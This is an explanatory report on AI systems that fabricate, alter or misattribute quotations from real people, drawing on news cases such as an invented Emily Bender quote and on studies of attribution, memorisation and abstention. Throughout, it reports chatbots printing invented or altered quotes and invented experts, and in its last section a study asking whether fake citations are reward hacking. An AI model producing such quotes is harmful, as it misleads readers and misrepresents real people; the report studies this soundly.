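# Fabricated quotations attributed to real people by AI systems

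## What counts as a fabricated quotation?

A fabricated quotation is wording that a text presents as a real person's exact words, although the person never said or wrote them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce such quotations, often without anyone intending it. They have appeared in news articles, books and court filings. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reported 26 faulty quotations in his own book.

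On 21 February 2024 Biharprabha, a news site in Patna, India, published an article about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta. The article quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, as saying that Meta "continues to struggle with addressing biases and misinformation within its AI models". Bender never said this and had no record of talking to anyone at the site, according to The Quint's *AI Invents Quote From Real Person in Article by Bihar News Site*.

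Bender gives many interviews and does not always hear when they appear, so she occasionally searches news aggregators for her own name. She found the article in one of those searches. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *How LLMs Are Breaking the News* (2024), an episode of the podcast she co-hosts, Bender recalled that she had no memory of the sentence and found no contact with the outlet when she searched her email. She asked the site to remove the quotation and print a retraction. Its co-founder, Abhishek Bharadwaj, replied that the site had prompted Google's Gemini model to write a story about BlenderBot 3's latest blunder, and that Gemini had produced the article, including the false quotation.

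The site removed the quotation and added a note at the foot of the article. Neither the note nor the article, bylined "BP Staff", told readers that a language model had written the text. Bender knew only from the email. The Quint also ran the article through several AI-text detectors but conceded that they are unreliable, so the main evidence that Gemini was responsible is Bharadwaj's admission. The admission is fairly good evidence, since a publisher gains little by making it.

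Bender told The Quint that the quotation did not sound like her, though she could see how someone might think it did. A reader who knew her work only slightly would have had no reason to question it.

### Wording and speaker

A writer who puts words in quotation marks and names a speaker claims that the words are exact and that this person said them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces direct quotation with the example "Quine said, 'Quotation has a certain anomalous feature'", which is true only if the philosopher W. V. Quine used those words. A report without quotation marks, such as one that Quine found quotation odd, needs only a looser match to what he said.

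The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), written for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, sets the same standard for chatbots that answer questions about the news. Quotations should give the exact words in the same order and attribute them to the right person or organisation. It adds that a verbatim quotation carries legal liability, and that readers expect it to be far more exact than a paraphrase.

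A quotation can be fabricated even if the quoted opinion is true or the speaker shares it. In 2023 Futurism found an AI-generated article on whether a robot plays Hagrid in the Harry Potter films. The article attributed a remark about robots that mimic emotions without feeling them to Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor it wrongly placed at Cambridge. Binns told Futurism that he more or less agreed with the remark, but he had never made it.

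A writer can therefore remove the quotation marks, and with them the claim about wording, but still leave a false statement in the text. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, a blog post by the commentator Brinsa, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a court filing did not exist. The lawyer corrected the filing by removing the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

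False quotations differ in which part is wrong. Suppose an engineer called Ruth Pell told a town council in 2019, "The dam will last ten years if you repair the spillway." Later articles might make any of these errors.

| Type | What the article prints | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | Pell said, "I would not let my children sleep below that dam." | Pell said nothing of the kind. |
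| Altered quotation | Pell said, "The dam will last ten years." | Pell attached a condition, and the article drops it inside the quotation marks. |
| Misattribution to the wrong speaker | The mayor said, "The dam will last ten years if you repair the spillway." | The words are real, but Pell said them. |
| Misattribution to the wrong source | Pell wrote in a 2021 newspaper column, "The dam will last ten years if you repair the spillway." | Pell said this to the council and wrote no such column. |
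| Invented witness | Tom Garrick, who farms below the dam, said, "I heard the wall crack in the night." | Garrick does not exist. |

Yezza and colleagues distinguish fabrication from alteration by whether somebody said something close to the printed words. Their examples come from a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters examined more than 3,000 chatbot answers in the summer of 2025. Perplexity, an AI search assistant, fabricated two quotations in an answer about a refuse strike in Birmingham, attributing one to the Unite union and one to the city council. Neither was in the sources it cited, and one stood under the heading "Key quotes". ChatGPT altered a quotation from Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, by having him speak of a "stupid trade war" when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several outlets had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade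 war, which is probably where the error began.

Altering a real quotation can do as much damage as inventing one. The European Parliament had stated that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity quoted it as saying that the criteria "remain unmet", which changed a statement of principle into a finding against Türkiye.

Presenting a paraphrase as a direct quotation is the most common way to fabricate a quotation, or at least the easiest to imagine. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article over quotations that an AI tool had generated, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The editor called them fabricated. The reporter said that a paraphrase from ChatGPT had replaced a direct quotation. If so, "altered quotation" is the more precise term, because the paraphrase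 was based on a real statement.

People can alter quotations without AI. In *Correcting the Record*, Bender (2024) objected to a BBC article on AI recipes that quoted her on the need for "a well-defined research question [to give the AI]". She had been talking about the question that an engineer would pursue in designing a recipe generator. The bracketed words, which the journalist or an editor had added, made her seem to recommend handing research questions to a chatbot. This is a borderline case because the insertion changed her meaning, but the article kept her own words and marked the insertion with square brackets.

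A misattributed quotation was said by someone other than the person credited. When ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", the words belonged to Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, and the article ChatGPT cited attributed them correctly. Researchers also study this error separately, and *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models credit quotations to speakers. People also use the term more loosely. By Bender's account, the note on the Biharprabha article acknowledged a "misattributed" quotation, although nobody had said the words.

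One passage can combine several of these faults. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that the site WinBuzzer had quoted EFF lawyer Corynne McSherry and linked to an article under her name. She had neither written the article nor said the words. The journalist repeated the quotation in two later stories.

EFF's worst example was a quotation from an invented person. The Arabian Post quoted a "Linh Nguyen" of EFF on neighbourhood policing, but nobody at EFF could remember such a colleague or find anyone of that name working on digital privacy. In June 2026 EFF's Josh Richman, writing on Techdirt, listed five more supposed EFF experts who do not exist, all quoted within two months by a single site. EFF could object because these people were said to work for it. An invented farmer or refugee has no employer to object, and there is no real person who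 could search for their own name and complain, as Emily Bender did.

Some related errors fall outside these types. Scholars who check citations use "quotation error" more broadly. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any inconsistency between cited information and its source, with or without quotation marks. A writer can also mislead readers by using an accurate, correctly attributed quotation to support a claim that the quoted paper does not back. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classifies this as "pragmatic distortion".

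This report covers fabricated quotations in text and transcripts. It discusses cloned voices and generated video only where a source addresses them together with false wording.

### Where a model's quotations come from

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In Fastmail's *Exploring AI with Emily M. Bender*, Bender describes the technology as designed to model the distribution of word forms in text.

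Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers after each error. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Adewumi, Habib and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe as this stage followed by fine-tuning for particular tasks. In much of the later training, people or other programs grade the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Factuality training, which rewards true statements or admissions of ignorance, belongs to this later stage.

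After training, a language model consists of numbers, with no stored library of documents to draw on. If a sentence appeared in thousands of places in the training data, the model may be able to reproduce it word for word. It usually can't do this for a remark that a professor made once on local radio. It can still write the professor's name, a verb such as "said" and an opening quotation mark, because that pattern is common in news stories, and then continue with words that seem plausible for that person.

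Hallucination is the usual term for plausible but false content that a model states as fact, including invented quotations. The term is broad, and *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes that breadth in the case of scholarly references, where the term covers both real papers cited with the wrong details and plausible inventions assembled from real parts.

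Bender told The Quint that when a model's output is true, "that is just by chance". This fairly describes the first training stage, which rewards likely text and does not separately test for truth. It is too strong for present systems, because training a model on feedback or giving it the right document can make true answers more likely.

In that last technique, called retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a database and places them in the model's input before it answers, so the words to quote may be there to copy. Grounding also ties each statement or quotation to a particular passage. A false quotation can therefore arise when the model has no text to copy from, or when it has the text and still gets it wrong, as ChatGPT did with Svyrydenko. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with real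 search results in their input still made up some of the web addresses they cited.

A reader usually cannot tell which situation produced a given quotation. *From Hallucination to Scheming* uses the term "provenance omission" for a model's failure to disclose that it generated something rather than retrieved it. Bharadwaj's email also lacks this information. It establishes that Gemini wrote the article, but not whether Gemini had any source on Bender in its input.

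### Accident, forgery and fiction

Nobody at Biharprabha seems to have meant to invent a quotation from Bender, who guessed that the people there did not know who she was. WinBuzzer's founder apologised to EFF and blamed AI tools the site used for research and citations. The false quotations were accidental in that nobody chose their wording, but someone did decide to publish them unchecked.

A forger knowingly passes off false words as genuine, whether by typing them or by asking a model for them. The printed sentence may look exactly like an accidental one, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the Pink Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* describes a site that ran made-up quotations about American opinion on Israel under the byline of the journalist Christiane Amanpour, who was supposedly writing dozens of articles a day for it. That byline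 is hard to explain as an accident. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, reported on an invented expert who was "expert in residence" at a website for art materials. That invention also looks deliberate, whereas EFF's nonexistent colleagues look more like accidental model output.

Models also repeat fake quotations that were already in circulation, copying a false source accurately. *How to breathe air when we're drowning in big tech's slop* (2026), a blog post, traces a fabricated quotation attributed to Amazon founder Jeff Bezos through social media and AI-generated articles into chatbot answers. Claude, Ecosia AI and Mistral repeated it as fact. Gemini appeared to have found a source exposing the fake, but combined it with an article that treated the quotation as real.

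Fiction, parody and role-play are different because author and audience both know that the named person did not say the words. A user who asks a chatbot for an imaginary argument between two dead philosophers is not deceived by the result. Chatbots that speak as historical figures rely on the same understanding, though it is less certain that every user shares it. At least one developer has written a rule of this sort. According to BOOM's *Meta AI Got Away With Fake Medical Advice and Racist Replies*, internal Meta standards seen by Reuters let the company's chatbot create false content as long as it explicitly acknowledged that the material was untrue.

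Such a rule works only while the label stays with the text, which is easy to copy without it. Yezza and colleagues report that Perplexity cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, as a source on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, without mentioning that the site publishes satire. A parody quotation repeated without its label becomes a false quotation to the next reader, even though its author deceived nobody.

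## How often do AI systems misquote people or credit the wrong speaker?

The error rate depends heavily on the task. In one test, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, named the right author for only about a quarter of real quotations. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 copied more than a thousand quotations from medical guidelines word for word. Neither test closely resembles the Biharprabha case, in which Gemini may have had no source text to copy from, and evidence is most limited for that kind of task.

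### Naming the author of a real quotation

The most complete test of whether models credit the right person is AttriBench, a dataset that Eliza Berman and colleagues at New York University released in April 2026 with *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave each model a short quotation, with no list of possible speakers, and checked whom it named. Earlier researchers had mostly let the model choose from a fixed list, often the characters in a novel.

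Berman and colleagues started with a corpus of about 500,000 quotations. They kept those of five to thirty words, took at most ten per author, and dropped any that the corpus listed under several authors. They mainly wanted to know whether models treat authors differently by race and gender. The corpus was 82% White and 64% male, and the White men in it were more famous on average. Models do better with famous authors, so a simple comparison using the raw corpus would have confused the effects of fame with those of race and gender.

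They therefore matched authors on fame, estimated from the number of Google results for each author's name. The scale is logarithmic, so an author with 10,000 results scores 4 and one with 100,000 scores 5. A program went through the Black women in the corpus, the smallest group, and matched each with a Black man, a White woman and a White man who had similar scores and a similar number of quotations. When the group averages began to diverge, it adjusted the next matches to bring them closer together. The researchers ran the program 100 times in different random orders and kept the run with the best combination of size, fame and balance.

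This "intersectional" set has 7,964 quotations from 2,968 authors, and the average fame of its four groups differs by less than 0.002 points. A "multirace" set of 7,656 quotations from 3,324 authors balances Asian, Black, Latino and White authors without regard to gender. Counting authors' names in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, gave similar fame rankings. The race labels are weaker because most depend on two language models agreeing, but a hand check of 200 authors found only two with a wrong race or gender label.

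The researchers tested 11 models with two prompts. The direct prompt asked who wrote a quotation, and the indirect prompt asked for a brief summary of the context in which it was written, which invites a name without requiring one. With the direct prompt, the best models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the correct author about 25 to 27% of the time on the intersectional set and 21 to 23% on the multirace set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Maverick and several others stayed below 10% on both.

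A low score can mean that a model named the wrong person or that it named nobody, and for the person misquoted these are very different. GPT-5.1's results on the intersectional set show the split. With the indirect prompt it named the right author 13.0% of the time. Averaged over the four equal groups, it named no author 57.8% of the time. That leaves about 29% of answers with a wrong name. (This is arithmetic on the published figures, not a result that the paper reports.)

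By the same calculation, GPT-5.1 gave a wrong name in about 60% of its answers to the direct prompt, because it left the author out only 13% of the time. It named someone about twice as often when asked outright, but roughly 69% of the names were wrong with either prompt. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, shows the same pattern, with about 75% of names wrong. If these models had omitted names mainly for quotations they could not identify, the names they gave without being asked should have been right more often.

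These figures probably overstate how often a chatbot user would get a wrong name today. Berman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model that had it except GPT-OSS-120B, which ran at its lowest setting, and they limited answers to one sentence. The models could not search the web, where many well-known quotations are easy to find. Newer models also exist, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. The balancing may also lower the scores, since it leaves out many of the famous White men whose words people quote most.

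*What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and other models were weak at identifying a quotation's author or source from the quotation alone. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search engines, which do have web access, and found all of them bad at citing news.

### Leaving the author out

Berman and colleagues call it "suppression" when a model leaves out an author, and they measure it in two ways:

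- Omission suppression is the probability that an answer to the indirect prompt names no author at all, when the model has only the quotation.
- Evidence-conditioned suppression is the probability that an answer to the indirect prompt lacks the right author's name, even though the name is in the input. It therefore counts wrong names as well as missing ones.

White men had the lowest rate of omission suppression in all 11 models. On average, their rate was 10 percentage points lower than the rate for Black men or White women, and 15 points lower than for Black women. GPT-5.1 left out 47.1% of the White men and 63.9% of the Black women. In the multirace set, White authors' rate was on average 8 points lower than Black authors' and 10 points lower than Latino and Asian authors'.

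"Suppression" is a strong word for leaving out a name nobody asked for, and Berman and colleagues say they don't consider either naming the author or leaving the name out to be correct. A model that doesn't know the author arguably should not name anyone. The difference between groups is harder to dismiss, because the quoted authors are equally famous by the researchers' measure. Models may still have seen Black women's quotations less often with the author's name attached, so the researchers searched Google for the full wording of 3,188 quotations together with the author's name. They found similar counts for all four groups.

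In a more direct test, the researchers supplied the answer. They added five quotations with their authors to the prompt, always including the quotation in question, marked with a similarity score of 1.0. With the direct prompt, accuracy became nearly perfect. With the indirect prompt, GPT-5.1's failure rate in naming the right author on the intersectional set fell from 87% to about 4%, on a random sample of 1,200 quotations. Llama 4 Maverick still failed about 21% of the time.

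The gaps between groups also shrank but did not close. The average difference between White men and Black women fell from 15 points to 4, and the difference between White authors and Latino or Asian authors fell from 10 to 6. GPT-5.1 failed on 4.2% of quotations by White authors and 12.1% of those by Asian authors, even though every prompt included the right name. The remaining failures mostly reflect how the models interpret a request that does not ask them to mention the author. When the researchers added the phrase "mentioning the author if relevant", every model was almost perfectly accurate for every group.

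So most of the wrong names in AttriBench come from models failing to recall the author, and very few from an inability to repeat a name they are given. That is encouraging for systems that look things up, although a real search rarely returns the exact quotation with its author and a perfect score.

### Producing a quotation from memory

Every quotation in AttriBench is real, and the model only has to name the person quoted. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model fabricates quotations, and a model that passes every item could still invent some when asked for quotations.

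To measure how often models invent quotations, researchers have to let a model write one and then check whether it exists. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *QUILL*, using models that are now old. They collected 600 passages, in English and in modern and classical Chinese, from articles that contained a well-known quotation. The model saw the text before and after the missing quotation and had to supply one that fitted.

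The researchers then looked for each quotation in a database of 32,022 quotations they had compiled, and searched for it online if it was not there. GPT-4o extracted the author and source from the search results, and people compared the evidence when the search engines disagreed. A quotation scored 1 if it was real and 0 if it was not.

By this measure, 79% of GPT-4o's quotations were real, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5-turbo, 48% for Llama 2 13B and 70% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the researchers added in a later revision. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones from the same family, but one model with 7 billion parameters scored 77%. Showing the models one or two worked examples first made no significant difference.

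A separate score measured whether the quotation came from the author or source named in the passage. GPT-4o scored 0.23, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.39. These scores are hard to convert into a misattribution rate because some passages may not name anyone. They do suggest that models often attribute genuine quotations to the wrong source, an error the authenticity score doesn't measure.

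The 79% could be wrong in either direction, because a search can miss a real but obscure quotation or turn up a popular fake on a website that treats it as genuine. The larger problem is that Xiao and colleagues sought famous lines, which are the easiest for a model to recall. When a news writer asks for a living linguist's comment on last week's chatbot, there may be no such comment to recall. In that case, the share of authentic quotations could be close to zero if the model answers at all.

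The closest evidence for 2026 models concerns scholarly references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* tested models on supplying references without web search. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% depending on the model. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a reference to a paper not found in the indexes, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail the researchers checked.

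The same study found that models could cite a real paper but credit the wrong authors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at producing references to real papers but named the correct authors less than half as often. The models generally made up new references and rarely repeated fabricated ones already circulating in the literature, so a list of known fakes would catch few of them.

Giving references is a different task from quoting people, because titles and journal names are short and standardised, whereas a quotation can be any sentence. It is reasonable to expect recent models to invent quotations at a substantial rate when they work from memory, but the 35% figure should not be used as an estimate of that rate. Counts of false quotations in court filings can't provide an estimate either, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI that contained no false quotations.

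### Quoting a supplied article

In February 2025 the BBC published a test of four AI assistants that search the web: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. BBC journalists reviewed the assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to Nieman Lab, 13% of the quotations the assistants sourced from BBC articles either differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article.

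The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC then repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the source of the Trudeau and Zelensky examples. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of the same four assistants, asking each to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off their sites. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

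Of these answers, 1,053 contained at least one direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with quotation accuracy. "Significant" meant that the fault had a material effect, for instance by misleading the reader. Journalists could also record "some issues" for lesser faults. The published counts give these shares:

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues | Don't know |
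|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 23% | 71% | 3% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 26% | 62% | 2% |
| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 25% | 60% | 4% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 36% | 34% | 10% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 28% | 55% | 5% |

The EBU highlights the 12% figure, which leaves out lesser faults. About 40% of answers had some quotation problem when those are included. That is a lot for text inside quotation marks, even if many of the faults were small. The journalists were fully satisfied with Gemini's quotations in only about a third of its answers.

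Some of the errors were fabrications. Gemini wrote that people describe Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", a phrase that does not appear in the source it cited. Other errors seem to come from replacing each word with a synonym. Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, had said that its members could not afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation", which keeps the general sense but sounds less angry than her actual words.

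The journalists told the EBU that 87 of the 128 answers with significant quotation errors contained at least one such error where the assistant cited the journalist's own organisation. These included 28 of Perplexity's 33 answers with such errors. A citation does not prove that the assistant had the full article in its input, but the broadcasters had made their articles available.

The BBC's 13% and the EBU's 12% should not be read as a trend, because the first is a share of quotations and the second is a share of answers. In the EBU figure, an answer with six quotations and one serious error counts the same as an answer whose only quotation is false. The EBU figure also combines fabricated wording, altered wording and wrong speakers, and the published counts do not separate them.

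The EBU (2025) compared the BBC's results across the two rounds. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem, which includes quotations, fell from 31% to 25%. The BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the underlying improvement may have been larger. The ChatGPT and Gemini answers came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models.

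A test from September 2026 suggests that AI systems have become much more reliable at copying text, at least under good conditions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models the same extracts from four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models answered 222 questions and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program then searched the cited section for each quotation, ignoring differences in capital letters, symbols and formatting, and allowing an ellipsis in the middle.

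All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 and all 682 from Gemini 3.8 Flash passed, as did 97.4% of the 960 from GPT-5.4. Eleven of the fourteen models scored at least 94.5%. The other three were all small, cheap models: GLM-4.7-Flash (78.8%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (69.0%) and GPT-4.1 mini (66.2%). A single changed word was enough for a quotation to fail, so a failed quotation was not necessarily invented.

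Newer models probably explain part of these high scores, but the test was also far easier than the EBU's. The instructions required exact copying, and the researchers wrote the questions so that the guidelines contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues call this close to a best case. Guidelines also have no speakers, so the models could not credit the wrong person.

A quotation can also pass the program's check and still mislead. The shortened version of Ruth Pell's remark about the dam would pass because Pell said those words in that order, even though it leaves out her condition.

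Zhang and colleagues looked for a related fault by having another model judge whether quotations fully supported the claims they accompanied. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the attached quotation gave the dose and no starting date. When the judging model searched the extracts for the missing support, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%, which means that Claude had usually quoted too little of a source that supported its claim.

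## Why do models invent quotations?

Models invent quotations mainly because they retain people's views and writing styles far better than exact sentences. A model that lacks the exact words is less likely to indicate this when the request names a familiar person or assumes the quotation exists. Supplying a source helps only if the text that reaches the model contains the speaker's exact words.

### Exact wording is hard to retain

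Models very often learn facts and styles without memorising verbatim any document that contains them, according to *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset for studying how models acquire knowledge. A model trained on dozens of interviews with Emily Bender could therefore produce a quotation that is close to her opinions and plausible in tone but contains no sentence she said.

Researchers usually test verbatim recall by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the same words. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tried this with Portuguese web text, and over 99% of the continuations matched the original for at most six words, which is shorter than most quotations. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), two open models reproduced the true continuation of a document about 2% of the time, but 11% to 14% of their outputs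 contained at least 50 consecutive tokens copied from the training corpus. Some of that text was probably boilerplate found in many documents, but the result suggests that a model can copy real text from a different document.

Models retain a few texts almost completely, which these averages don't show. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. A passage counted as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. The 0.1% threshold is also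 generous for judging whether a model can quote accurately, because it means one success in a thousand attempts and a person who wants a quotation usually asks once.

Cooper and colleagues ran a control experiment that comes close to a test of quotations. They used Phi 4, a Microsoft model, which was a useful control because its developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. When tested on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it reproduced nothing unique to the book, but it did reproduce a few famous passages that Coates quotes, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Those passages very likely appeared many times elsewhere in its training data. So models do retain some quotations, mostly widely copied ones, which fits GPT-4o's fairly good score in *QUILL*.

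*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of repetition directly by training models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with passages randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Memorisation depended on how frequent a passage was relative to the whole corpus, so a password that appeared once in the small corpus was easier to recover than one that appeared once in the large corpus. Models could also forget a passage that appeared early in training and never again. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, thirty times Hubble's larger corpus, so it would probably be even less likely to memorise a passage that appeared only once.

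The number of repetitions a model needs to remember a sentence varies. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *Position* (2026) concludes from experiments by Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts that true memorisation needs a non-trivial amount of repetition. But the memorised passages in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) include some that appeared five times or fewer. This may be partly because some sentences are predictable enough to reproduce without much memory of them. Wei and colleagues note that simplicity and repetition are hard to separate in ordinary models.

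A model can learn some details of a scholarly reference without learning the rest. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appeared in training data. The model reproduced references almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,200 citations. It learned titles and first authors earliest, needed many more repetitions for journal names and numbers, and hardly learned publication years at all. It also confused some highly cited papers whose titles and authors overlapped. If models learn quotations in a similar way, they would learn the speaker and topic well before the exact words.

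### Small errors add up

Longer quotations are harder to reproduce exactly because every word has to be right. Suppose a model recalls each token of a 30-token sentence with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that the whole sentence is exact is 0.97^30, or about 40%. At 0.99 per token the chance is about 74%, and reaching 90% would take about 0.9965 per token. At 0.97, the model would get exactly one token wrong in about 37% of attempts, which would usually produce an altered quotation that looks fine.

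These figures do not describe any real model, and the assumption of independence is false. A wrong word changes the context for every word after it, so errors tend to cluster. A thoroughly memorised passage tends to be right throughout.

Models can favour a slightly wrong version of a passage over the exact one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 50-token test but also counted continuations with up to five token edits. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, this added 1,606 passages that the exact test had missed. In 1,289 of them, the model could produce a close version of Fitzgerald's text but never the exact wording, because the sampling method considered only the 40 most likely tokens at each position and at least one correct token was not among them.

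Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space next to a dash or a variant spelling, and some may come from different editions of the novel. Both studies also tested models that continue text, not chatbots that answer questions, so the numbers don't apply directly to someone who asks a chatbot for a quotation.

### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

A model that recalls a quotation poorly can abstain instead of inventing one. Whether it abstains seems to depend partly on how familiar the person's name is.

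*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined how Google's Gemma 2 models internally distinguish items they know about from items they don't. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, and the researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these lists into simpler components. Some components were active almost only for known items, and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first kind, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

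The researchers then changed the strength of these components while the model responded to 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the "unknown" component in the smaller Gemma model made it abstain almost every time, and could even make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that component from the model's weights made it abstain much less often. Strengthening the "known" component had only a slight effect overall, though in one case the model invented details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The evidence was therefore weakest for the shift from abstaining to inventing, which is the most relevant change for fabricated quotations.

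*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of components, called "can't answer" features, appear to be active by default whenever a user asks the chatbot something. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar names and topics, suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it had no record of such a person. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport, on one occasion chess.

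The study's example of an error the researchers did not induce is closer to a false quotation. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline the question about Karpathy too. The model had enough information to recognise him and guess his field, but not enough to name one of his papers.

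The same mechanism would explain a false quotation from Bender, whose name appears in many articles about language models. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have traced a fabricated quotation inside a model in this way. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to change the features far more than the original prompts did, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

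Later work gives stronger evidence that familiarity can stop a model from abstaining. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models on Polish names. Only Gemma-4-12B abstained without intervention, so Brzezinka adjusted a single "familiarity" direction at one layer of that model. Turning it down raised abstention on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and turning it up lowered abstention on unknown names from 73% to zero.

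This is harmful because familiarity is a poor guide to whether the model has the answer. In an earlier study, Brzezinka found that similar signals separated famous Polish names from invented ones almost perfectly but gave much less information about whether the answer would be correct. The mismatch is worse for quotations, because a name can be familiar from thousands of articles even if the model has never processed the sentence the user wants.

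Some models rarely decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a range of models with questions about people and found that one group often declined, while another always wrote a confident biography. In Brzezinka's study, Qwen3-14B confidently answered questions about obscure people and places, although it was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of subjects.

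### The request assumes that a quotation exists

Someone who asks what Bender said about BlenderBot 3 assumes that she said something about it. If she did not, the only truthful reply is to correct that assumption. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "can't answer" features are also active when Claude questions a premise, so a familiar name may make such corrections less likely too.

The best evidence on whether asking for a quotation leads models to invent one comes from research on citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models at different stages of training 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct citation, which Naboulsi checked by searching four databases for similar titles. Naboulsi then compared each model's answers with and without a request for citations, so that only the prompt changed.

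Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had been trained further, for example to follow instructions. The three original base models, which had only learned to predict text, fabricated slightly less when asked. The gap between these two effects was 47.8 percentage points. It fell to 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that also fabricated more when asked.

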